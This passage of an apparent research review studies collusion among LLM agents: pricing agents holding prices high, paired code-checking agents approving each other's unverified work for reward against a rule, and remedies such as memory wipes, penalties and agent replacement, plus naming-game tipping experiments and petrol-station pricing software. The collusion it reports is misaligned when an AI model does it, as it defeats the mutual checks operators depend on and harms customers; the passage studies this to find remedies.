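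The result may overstate the benefit to customers. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, which the grades also measure, and sent firms notices instructing them to diversify. Firms could make both products to improve their grade and still keep total output low. Their profits were 16 per cent lower than with no rule, but the fines may account for some of that. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the more detailed notices.

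A ban in the prompt worked much better in Keppo and colleagues' check with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents told to avoid collusion charged 1.04 on average, just above cost and 29 per cent below the competitive price. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 Mini result in *Institutional AI*. One possible reason is that agents in a pricing game have an obvious way to comply, which is to charge less. In the two-product market, the notice told firms both to avoid specialising and to maximise their own profit, although each had one product that was cheaper to make. Keppo and colleagues also ran each pairing only five times.

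Even where the ban works, a firm would have good reason to delete the sentence, because at a price of 1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit. An outsider would struggle to check whether the firm had deleted it, and asking the model isn't reliable either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

### High prices that nobody has tried to dislodge

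These experiments show that LLM agents can reach high prices quickly, without instructions to collude and with several different models. They provide much less evidence about lock-in. Keppo and colleagues ended each run once prices had been close together for 100 rounds, so they couldn't see whether the pattern would last. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues applied each rule from the first round and never lifted it. Their fines mostly prevented firms from dividing the market. Nobody knows whether fines would break up a division that had lasted for many rounds, or whether firms would divide the market again once the fines stopped.

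Lee's runs come closest to testing whether sellers get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Four DeepSeek sellers with the same prompt ended near the competitive price in half the runs and well above it in many of the others, so the same agents could reach a better outcome for customers under the same conditions. A market's prices in rounds 51 to 100 were also a good predictor of its prices 100 rounds later.

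In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which was bad for them as well as for customers. Each earned about 0.034 a round, compared with 0.082 at the competitive price. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much. The agents described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave. It wasn't a Nash equilibrium, and they could have found that out by trying a lower price once.

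Nobody forced such a cut, so we don't know whether the sellers would have learned from it or gone back to 3.00. Fish and colleagues' method of rewinding a run could answer this. They changed an agent's notes and measured only the next price, but a researcher could change the notes or the price in a settled market and let both sellers continue for another hundred rounds.

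## Experiments: removing the incentive, the partner or the memory after agents have colluded

To test for lock-in, researchers have to start with agents that have already settled into a bad pattern, change one thing and see what the agents do next. Cahyono did this with the pairs of LLM agents that had drifted into approving each other's work against the rule, using a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had published earlier in 2026.

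In each episode, both agents check some code and then judge each other's work. Under the rule, an agent may approve only if it has seen the complete log of its partner's work. That log never fits into the agents' messages, so they should always reject. But an agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on the agent's work is right, so approving usually earns more points. An episode counts as collusive when both agents approve.

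### Resuming the same history

Each pair of agents played with the reward in place until both had approved each other's work in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the full record and resumed it many times, each time with a different change. Most of these continuations ran for five episodes, whereas Fish and colleagues had rewound their pricing runs to measure a single price. The experiment used 45 saved records, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 runs in all.

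Cahyono also ran 15 pairs per model that never received a reward, and none of them colluded in ten episodes. Comparing them with the rewarded pairs shows that agents don't start colluding without a reward, but not whether they stop once the reward is removed. Resuming a history tests this because the agents lose the reward but keep the record of having colluded.

Pairs that have colluded differ in which tasks they faced, how long they took to start colluding and whether they made an explicit agreement. With only 15 pairs per group, these differences could hide a remedy's effect or be mistaken for one. Resuming each pair's history under several conditions avoids this problem by comparing the pair with itself on the same tasks.

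Chance still affects the results, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied simulated markets to test whether LLM sellers punish price cuts. They removed much of this noise by giving both copies the same random seeds, so the copies would behave alike until the forced cut. When they made no change, the copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls to models that Tran and Yu ran themselves, but in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls to OpenAI's models. Cahyono didn't fix the seeds but instead checked whether a change moved most histories in the same direction.

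Cahyono also selected only histories from pairs that colluded within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to collude might have stopped more easily.

### Ending the reward or adding a penalty

After each change, both agents approved in this share of episodes:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward ends, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
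| Reward ends, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One new agent, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One new agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Two new agents, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two new agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Ending the reward without telling the agents made almost no difference to collusion. When agents saw a notice at the start of every episode that the reward had ended, collusion fell noticeably only for GPT-6-Luna, and in just 8 of 15 histories, so the drop could be chance. One DeepSeek agent, which the protocol required to reject, wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

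Without the reward, approving neither helped nor hurt the agents, and only their record kept the pattern going. This is a weaker trap than the A/B game, where an agent that is the only one to leave the bad equilibrium earns less.

Cahyono cut some histories off before the first joint approval, when the record consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow approval based on a summary. The agents then approved in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't simply repeating their most common past action. But they had little reason to keep rejecting correct work, because it had earned them nothing. The test doesn't show whether they would have stopped if rejecting had been rewarded.

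Whether collusion survives an announcement may also depend on the task, even for the same model. In a small trial with five histories, GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code. They still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward ended silently, but in only 1 of 25 when they were told it had ended.

In another test, the reward continued but an agent lost 10 points each time it approved without the complete log. When the agents saw only a lower score, the penalty had no significant effect in any model. It may have been too small. If both agents have done their work correctly and both approve, each earns 20 points without the penalty and 10 with it. If both reject, each earns nothing. With the penalty, an agent no longer gains from its own approval, but the pair still does better by approving. A penalty above 20 points would remove the joint gain as well, but Cahyono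 tried only one size. Garra (2026) found in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that a penalty based on expected damages brought LLM sellers close to competitive prices.

When an audit message explained that the approval had broken the rule, GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell to 19 per cent, with a drop in all 15 histories. The penalty was the same as before, so the explanation must have caused the drop. DeepSeek's collusion fell in 6 histories, a small but probably real effect. Gemini's fell in 3, which could easily be chance.

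### Replacing one agent or both

Cahyono replaced an agent with another of the same model by wiping its memory and giving the newcomer its place and name. With no reward, the newcomer never approved unverified work, so joint collusion stopped. But the agent that kept its memory still approved unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna's remaining agent about the replacement changed nothing. An operator who counted only joint approvals would miss that one of the two checks was still unreliable.

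Q-learning sellers mostly stopped colluding when Eschenbaum and colleagues paired them with new rivals, because each seller had adapted to its old rival. The LLM agents had instead learned to accept a summary as sufficient evidence, which they could do with any partner.

When the reward continued, the newcomer always rejected at first but often learned to approve. Within five episodes, the pair colluded at least twice in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Pairs of two new agents did so in 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 4 of 15 with Gemini.

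The habit returned faster with GPT-6-Luna mainly because the agent that kept its memory was already approving. When both agents were new, each approved 31 per cent of the time. If they chose independently, both would approve in about 10 per cent of episodes, close to the 12 per cent observed. When one agent kept its memory, it approved 75 per cent of the time and the newcomer 40 per cent. Independent choices at those rates would lead both to approve in 30 per cent of episodes, and the observed figure was 33 per cent. The newcomer's approval rate was not reliably higher than in an all-new pair. With Gemini, the newcomer's rate was reliably higher, at 49 per cent compared with 22 per cent in an all-new pair.

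Collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer was a different company's model. In every combination of models, this happened more often than when both agents were new. Pairs with a DeepSeek newcomer colluded again in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 13 of 30 for pairs that combined GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. The newcomer's model affected how quickly collusion returned.

Replacing both agents is the simplest form of coordinated retraining, and its effect depends on whether the reward is still there. While the reward remains, two agents that reject correct work are not in equilibrium, because either would earn 10 points by approving. A joint reset can move agents from one equilibrium to another, but it can't keep them in behaviour that isn't an equilibrium. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, the reset delayed collusion. The original pairs had needed six or seven episodes on average to form the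 habit, so five episodes may have been too few to see collusion return in most of the new pairs.

An operator should therefore remove the reward before replacing any agent. Replacing the agents one at a time should then also work, since newcomers didn't pick up the habit from their partners during the five episodes. Replacing both together would mainly avoid a period in which one agent still approved unverified work. If the reward remained, replacing them one at a time would probably fail, because the first newcomer could learn to approve unverified work before the operator replaced the other agent. Cahyono didn't test such a sequence.

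### Wiping all or part of the record

Wiping both memories after the reward ended stopped collusion in all 45 histories. Deleting only part of both agents' memory often did not:

| Deleted after the reward ends | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
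| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the private reflections that agents wrote after each episode had the least effect. Deleting past messages worked completely for GPT-6-Luna and not at all for DeepSeek. For Gemini, the effect depended on how the collusion had begun. After the deletion, pairs that had drifted into collusion colluded in 11 of 50 episodes, while pairs that had made an explicit agreement did so in 22 of 23, perhaps because they had repeated the agreement in their reasons for later verdicts. A partial wipe that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

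Forgetting old episodes can also end collusion. In a trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. Agents that remembered five colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory. Among agents that remembered every episode, the collusion rate stayed at 72 per cent for ten episodes. Collusion therefore seems to have depended on remembering that approval had once been rewarded, and later unrewarded approvals didn't sustain it.

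Cahyono's agents had the full transcript in their prompt, whereas many deployed agents store summaries or retrieve selected records. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when a retrieved record closely resembles the current task, agents tend to produce a similar output, which spreads past errors. A system that keeps retrieving old approvals might therefore preserve a habit that agents would lose if they saw only recent records.

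Memory can also outlast a correction to an agent's instructions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it store memories of users who preferred quick answers, and then restored the original description. The agent's decisiveness score rose from 2 to 7, then fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the change remained. The test used just five tasks, but it suggests that restoring a prompt may not fully restore an agent's behavior if the agent keeps the memories it stored under the altered prompt.

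Researchers can also change the record's content instead of deleting it. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents played games in which they would all do better by cooperating, but longer records often led them to cooperate less. In one game, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of cooperation, and cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. The number of visible rounds was unchanged, so the record's content mattered, not just its length. But the agents could see only two real rounds, so the result doesn't show whether they would keep cooperating if they saw the true record again.

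### A wiped record is not a retrained model

None of Cahyono's changes altered a model's weights. A full memory wipe was bound to work because it leaves an agent with the same prompt and weights as a new one, and new agents in this game follow the rule. It would not remove a habit that training had put into the weights.

Tran and Yu trained a small language model to set prices against a rival that copied its last price, so the rival soon matched any price cut. The model learned to keep its price high. They then paired it with a copy of itself. Both copies charged about twice their cost, slightly above the price that would maximise their joint profit, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. When the researchers forced either copy to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other did not respond, so the cut was profitable. The copies kept their prices high even though the threat that had taught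 the model to avoid price cuts was gone. The same thing happened in all three training runs.

Wiping the sellers' price history wouldn't make them forget this training. They would need further training in a market where they could learn that price cuts are profitable. Training each seller against copies of itself might work, since the same model, when previously untrained, ended up close to the competitive price that way. But the choice of training partner matters. When the model trained against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the resulting agent could then keep prices high by punishing a 10 per cent cut.

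Retraining can change how an LLM agent responds to its record. Liu and colleagues trained a model on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rate in one game rose from 35 to 100 per cent, even though the examples came from a different game. But they retrained the model before play began, not after agents had stopped cooperating. Retraining agents at that later point and letting them continue with the same record would show whether retraining can overcome a bad history or whether an operator has to wipe the history as well.

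### Making the rule possible to follow

Of the remedies that left the agents' memory intact, removing the conflict between the rule and the reward worked best. Cahyono told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs, then gave one agent in each pair faulty work for three episodes. The other agent approved it in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents whose memory had been wiped. The agents still had a record of approving summaries, but they went back to checking the evidence as soon as they could get it.

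This remedy is easier to use than a penalty because nobody has to catch a violation first. However, the operator has to know what caused the problem. Cahyono had built the cause into the game, but in a real system it might be hard to find.

In further trials with ten histories, GPT-6-Luna's habit was narrow. Colluding agents approved 50 of 60 pieces of work without the complete log. But when an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, they admitted every time that it had not, even though their partner lost 10 points as a result. When a new rule required only one line of the partner's test results, they never approved work without it. An operator could therefore have found the problem by asking these agents, at least while they had no reason of their own to hide it.

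### Two markets with no clean baseline

Cahyono's two market trials show that the same design can mislead. Three pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled on prices near the level that maximizes their joint profit. Over the next ten periods per pair, both sellers stayed in that range in all 30 periods when Cahyono replaced neither, in 9 when he replaced one, and in 1 when he replaced both. Replacement seems to have ended the collusion, but by raising prices. New sellers opened near the price ceiling stated in their prompt, which was above the joint-profit maximum.

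In the other market, an auction with five buyers and five sellers, prices stayed the same for ten rounds under every change, even after Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and messages. The sellers could still see the last price in the public record of trades, and they matched it. Each had only one unit to sell per round, so undercutting would have gained them nothing, and nothing pushed prices towards the competitive level.

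## Experiments: overturning an established convention

When Cahyono ended the reward and replaced one agent in a colluding pair, the newcomer never approved unverified work, but its partner mostly continued to. The partner had nothing to gain by copying the newcomer. In a coordination game, agents gain by matching one another, so a few agents that always make the same choice might get the others to switch to it. Researchers have tested this on language models and on people, mostly with a task called the naming game.

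### The naming game

Two agents drawn at random from a group each choose a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) describe in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they differ. In later rounds, it meets other partners. Its prompt contains the rules, the list of names in random order, and both players' choices and the points from its last five rounds. The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a group, so the agents aren't told to reach agreement across the group.

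Suppose there are two names and a share x of the other players use the first. Choosing the first earns 150x − 50 on average, and choosing the second earns 100 − 150x, so the better choice is whichever name more than half the others use. Everyone using the same name is an equilibrium, whichever name it is, and the payoff is the same for both. The game therefore shows how hard it is to change a convention when neither name has a higher payoff.

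Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four models in groups of 24 agents, which chose names from a set of ten letters. At first, two agents chose the same name only about one time in ten. Names that happened to produce a few more matches then spread, until every agent in the group used the same one. Groups using three of the models agreed within 15 rounds, while those using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

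Agents need a record of past rounds to settle on a convention. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) gave groups of ten agents ten made-up labels. In 45 runs without a record, no group ended in agreement. With a record of the last three or ten meetings, every group agreed at some point, but some didn't keep to it. Even with a record, groups running a Qwen model with 14 billion weights agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs, while groups running a smaller or a larger version of the model each did so in all 18.

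### A bias that no single agent has

Some names won far more often than others, even when agents showed no preference for them at the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two names, Q and M. In the first round, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. After a match it almost always repeated the name, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's, whichever name that was.

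A difference appeared in the third round, among agents that had failed to match twice. These agents switched to M 85 per cent of the time when their latest partner had chosen M, but switched to Q only 45 per cent of the time when their latest partner had chosen Q. This raised M's overall share to 56 per cent. Agents then met more partners who used M, and all 40 groups settled on it. So did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be due to chance.

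A developer who tested one agent at a time, without a history, would have found no bias in any of these models. To detect the bias, the test would have to include the mixed records that agents build up by playing with one another.

### How many committed agents it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds. They started groups in which every agent remembered only matches on one name, then added a committed minority that always chose the other name.

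As a simple benchmark for the results, suppose ordinary agents choose whichever name most of their last five partners used. If few agents are committed, an ordinary agent seldom meets three of them in five rounds. When it does, it switches too, and for a while it passes the new name on to its partners. In a large group, these switches die out if fewer than about 17 per cent of the agents are committed and lead to more switches if the share is higher. The tipping point is far below one half because each agent judges the group by its last few partners, and such a small sample is sometimes misleading.

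The language models differed widely from this yardstick and from each other:

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |

Claude's groups had no clear favourite and were equally easy to move in either direction. In the other models, the name that tended to win from a fresh start was also harder to overturn. These figures are rough, since each test was run only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. For every model except Llama 3, a change counted only if it happened within 30 rounds.

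Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, even though the first agent to leave gets 150 fewer points that round. They made mistakes often in one equilibrium and rarely in the other, and Bergin and Lipman showed that such a difference can decide where a population ends up.

A new convention should outlast the committed agents that imposed it if the group would keep to it without interference. With the three models other than Llama 3.1, groups that had agreed on either name kept to it when nobody interfered, so the committed agents could probably leave once they had converted everyone. Ten committed agents can also move a Llama 3.1 group from M to Q, but the group would probably return to M after they left.

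### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Language models have probably trained on some of the many published papers on naming games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may simply be reproducing known results. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup was familiar, what a player should do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, because models could still recognise the game's structure.

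They also point to a rule in the simulation code that cuts an agent's list of names down to the one it last matched on. This makes another match on that name more likely, whatever the model would have done.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend that rule as a standard part of the naming game. The rule applies equally to all names, so it can't explain why groups favour some of them. The researchers also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A single pair can sensibly stay with the first name that works, but if every agent in a group did this rigidly, different pairs would stick to different names and the group would never agree.

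Their other main argument is that agents following a memorised script would not let a committed minority overturn their convention. This is less convincing, because a model that has learned about coordination games may also have learned to follow its recent partners. Agents using the yardstick rule do this, and a committed minority of 17 per cent overturns their convention. The differences between names are better evidence, since nothing in the theory of coordination games favours M over Q or predicts that Llama 3.1 will drop Q unprompted.

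The source of the agents' behaviour may not matter to someone running a group of them, because deployed models have the same training as the ones in the experiments. It matters more for predicting what agents will do in an unfamiliar task, where they have no published result to imitate.

### Who meets whom

Groups of 24 with a few runs each give only a rough idea of a tipping point. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents, with 200 runs for each size of committed minority. Because querying a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, they used tables from an earlier study that list how likely each of four models is to choose each word after every possible five-round history. The agents chose between the words in eleven pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young", taken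 from a benchmark for social stereotypes.

The critical share is the smallest committed minority that changed the convention in at least half the runs. The table gives its median across the word pairs, first for fully mixed groups, where any agent can meet any other, and then for groups where each agent has only four fixed partners. The weaker word in a pair is the one that usually loses when a fully mixed group starts with no convention.

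| Model | Overturning the weaker word, fully mixed | Overturning the stronger word, fully mixed | Overturning the weaker word, four partners | Overturning the stronger word, four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 17% | 5% | 12% |
| Phi-4 | 26% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 44% | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.2% | 24% | 0.3% | 31% |

These medians leave out three cases, all with Llama 3.1, in which the convention collapsed without any committed agents.

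For GPT-4o and Phi-4, fixed partners made conventions easier to overturn, likely because some agents have several committed partners by chance. If 12 per cent of agents are committed, about 7 per cent of the others have at least two among their four partners, so they hear the new word at least half the time. These agents can switch early and then influence their other partners. But for Llama 3.1, fixed partners made its stronger words harder to dislodge.

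The position of the committed agents mattered even more. Passaro and colleagues built a network in which most agents had few partners and a few had dozens. The median critical share was 16 per cent when the committed agents held random positions, 35 per cent when they held the positions with the fewest partners, and 3 per cent when they held those with the most.

The number of connections the committed agents had explains these three figures. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents had about 55 partners each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they accounted for about 16 per cent of all connections. The least-connected 35 per cent, with four or five partners each, also accounted for about 16 per cent. In all three cases, the convention tipped when committed agents made up roughly a sixth of the partners that an ordinary agent meets. To judge how secure a convention is, an operator should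 count connections as well as agents.

Changing the network can also alter the outcome without any committed agents. Fully mixed groups of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" rather than "he" at this size, while groups with four fixed partners per agent settled on "he" 95 per cent of the time. With "young" and "old", fully mixed Llama 3.1 groups never agreed, but groups with four fixed partners per agent always did. When the researchers kept four partners per agent but constantly reshuffled them, the groups no longer agreed. Small clusters of agents evidently had to settle on a word among themselves before it could spread.

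Other ways of choosing partners keep a group divided. Saab and Abdallah tested a system that let agents meet only if they had similar preferences, which cut emerging camps off from one another. Of 126 mixed-model groups with a record of past rounds, 21 ended in agreement, compared with 78 when the same number of conversations was spread randomly over all agents. Some mixed groups stayed divided even when different models met often, although each of those models could reach agreement with copies of itself. As with the LLM sellers, the effect of mixing models is hard to predict from how each behaves alone.

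A critical share also depends on how long researchers wait. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) let committed agents move through a network by swapping places with their neighbours, while ordinary agents followed the local majority. In most settings, everyone eventually adopted the new convention. More committed agents and more movement made this happen sooner.

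### Tipping points in groups of people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online to play the naming game in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people named a picture of a face, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

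The old name survived in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent. On average, only 6 per cent of the other participants in those groups were using the new name at the end. In the four groups with 25 to 27 per cent confederates, between 72 and 100 per cent of participants adopted the new name, and everyone did in the group with 31 per cent. Two matched groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

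The participants' choices fitted a rule much like the yardstick above, but with a memory of about 9 to 13 rounds instead of five. A longer memory makes a run of committed partners less likely to mislead someone. With a memory of 12 rounds, Centola and colleagues' model has a tipping point of 24.3 per cent in large groups. They stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and ten groups are too few to locate the tipping point precisely even for this task. Outside the experiment, people may also be emotionally attached to a convention, although in the model this raises the tipping point only slightly.

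Unlike the choice between two names for a face, many conventions leave people worse off. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied norms that become harmful because people's preferences gradually change. Their large laboratory experiment tested a threshold model, in which pressure to conform sustains a norm until enough people have abandoned it. Shymanski and colleagues summarise the result as showing that measurable features of a population can predict the tipping point.

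The A/B game shows why such a prediction requires knowing the payoffs. If the payoff when both partners choose A rose gradually from 4 to 6, the share of agents that must choose A before others follow would fall from two thirds to two fifths. All-B would still be an equilibrium, so a population could stay there even though the payoff from all-A would now be three times as high.

### Bots that make occasional random choices

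A committed minority needs to know which convention it wants. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether simple programs that didn't know the solution could help a stuck group.

People played a game in networks with 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. The goal was for no two neighbours to have the same colour, and players earned more the sooner the whole network achieved this. They could see only their neighbours' colours and had five minutes. Every network had a solution, but groups often got stuck. Suppose a player has three neighbours, one of each colour. Any choice clashes with one of them, so the player has no reason to change. If the clashing neighbour also has one neighbour of each colour, the conflict remains even though both players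 are doing the best they can.

In some sessions, bots replaced three of the players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked a colour that reduced conflicts with its neighbours, if such a colour existed. Some bots always did this, while others chose a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had the most connected positions, the least connected ones or random ones. Including the sessions without bots, the experiment involved 4,000 people in 230 sessions.

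Without bots, 20 of 30 groups solved the problem in time, and the median time was 232 seconds. When bots with 10 per cent noise held the most connected positions, 17 of 20 groups solved it, and the median fell to 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of noise and position differed clearly from the groups without bots. One success among nine comparisons could be luck, but a test of all the conditions together also found a difference. The result held in a further experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots.

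Bots that never chose at random reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. They also made the people around them less likely to try an apparently worse colour, which is sometimes the only way out. Bots with 30 per cent noise broke up unresolvable conflicts but created too many new ones, and even people in poorly connected positions began to choose more erratically. Bots with 10 per cent noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the time spent in unresolvable ones. People in central positions experimented more, while those at the edges chose more steadily.

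The timing helps to explain this. At 10 per cent, a bot makes a random choice about once every 15 seconds, which gives its neighbours time to adjust. At 30 per cent, it makes one every 5 seconds, so a neighbour that has just adapted to the bot's colour may soon have to change again.

Shirado and Christakis also tried fixing three central positions at colours from a known solution, which is much like adding committed agents. This worked about as well as the bots with 10 per cent noise, but the bots needed no knowledge of the solution or of the rest of the network. The bots helped most when the network had few solutions.

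### When payoffs hold the convention in place

When a group changes from one name to another, everyone ends up earning as much as before, but the agents who move first lose points during the change. If a quarter of the agents are committed to a new name, each of them loses 12.5 points a round on average at first, while the others gain 62.5. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, note that people who move early often lose by it, even when everyone shares a reason to change. In the experiments, the researchers controlled the committed agents and absorbed these losses, but in a market someone would have to pay for them.

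Payoffs can also make the required minority much larger. Suppose agents in the A/B game remember their last 12 partners and choose the best reply to what those partners did. By the same calculation that gives about 24 per cent for two equally good names, it would take about 43 per cent committed to A to move a large population out of all-B. Moving it from all-A to all-B, the worse convention, would take only about 10 per cent committed to B.

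Committed agents are even less useful when the others have no reason to match them. A seller that always charged a low price might bring its rivals' prices down, but the rivals could profit from raising them again once that seller left.

The noisy bots also had favourable conditions, because everyone wanted the same outcome and a few temporary clashes could be enough to reach it. Once the group found a solution, no player had a reason to change colour. In the A/B game, three bots that occasionally tried A would mostly teach their partners that A isn't worth choosing. Gächter, an economist who wrote a commentary on the noisy-bot experiment, compares its players to the hunters in a stag hunt. He suggests testing how the best amount of noise changes with the incentives for local and global coordination.

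Randomness and committed agents may work better together. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations of 1,000 people, including some "explorers". An innovation took off quickly when more than 25 per cent of people were committed to it. When less than 19 per cent were committed, it never took off within 50,000 steps, however many explorers there were. Between these levels, the time it took depended largely on the share of explorers. Extra exploration might therefore replace some committed agents, but only when the committed minority is already close to the tipping point.

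An attacker could use all these methods to replace a good convention with a bad one. It would only need to place ordinary agents with fixed opinions in well-connected positions. Passaro and colleagues point out that the attacker could do this without breaking into any agent or sending it false information. An operator could respond by limiting how many partners a new agent can have, or by adding committed agents of its own. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* analyses a model in which, once enough agents are committed to the established opinion, adding opponents wins over the rest only gradually, with no sudden switch. But if a better convention came along later, the operator would have to reprogram or remove its committed agents before the group could adopt it.

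## Deployed systems: pricing software and reforms of trading rules

When researchers study software that firms use, they mostly have a record of prices and must infer the rest, sometimes including whether a firm uses pricing software at all. In a laboratory, by contrast, they can wipe an agent's memory, add a committed minority of agents or rerun a market from the moment before a price cut.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

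The best evidence that learning software has raised prices outside a laboratory comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that margins (retail price minus wholesale price) rose after a station adopted pricing software, but only if the station had local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

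No public list shows which stations use such software. But German stations must report every price change to a public database, so the researchers looked there for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each marker, the team found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within a four-week period, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Some may have changed for other reasons, such as a new manager, but most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers began to sell the software widely in Germany.

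Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-run station might be more likely both to buy the software and to earn a high margin. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for its stations, but its decision to do so shouldn't depend on how well any one station is run. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. This method would still overstate the software's effect if some other change in headquarters' pricing policy raised margins at the same time.

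The average effect depends on how the researchers identify adopters. In the 2021 version of the study, which used three markers, 30 per cent of stations counted as adopters and margins rose by an average of 9 per cent. The result for small markets where every station adopted hardly changed between versions. The 2021 version found a 38 per cent increase when both stations in a two-station market adopted, and Clark and Ershov's summary gives almost 40 per cent for small markets. The 38 per cent increase came to 3.2 cents a litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. When only one of two stations adopted, margins didn't change.

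Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut each other. If so, they weren't learning from scratch. Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which did, needed about 850,000 periods, and even a station that changes its price 22 times a day makes only about 8,000 changes a year. Clark and Ershov say that suppliers first train their programs on past prices and sales, which would save time. Another possible reason for the delay is that managers took a year to let the software run unsupervised, although suppliers say that most customers do let it run that way.

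### What else could have raised margins

Better demand forecasts can't easily explain the result. They should also help stations without local rivals, but those stations saw no significant change in margins.

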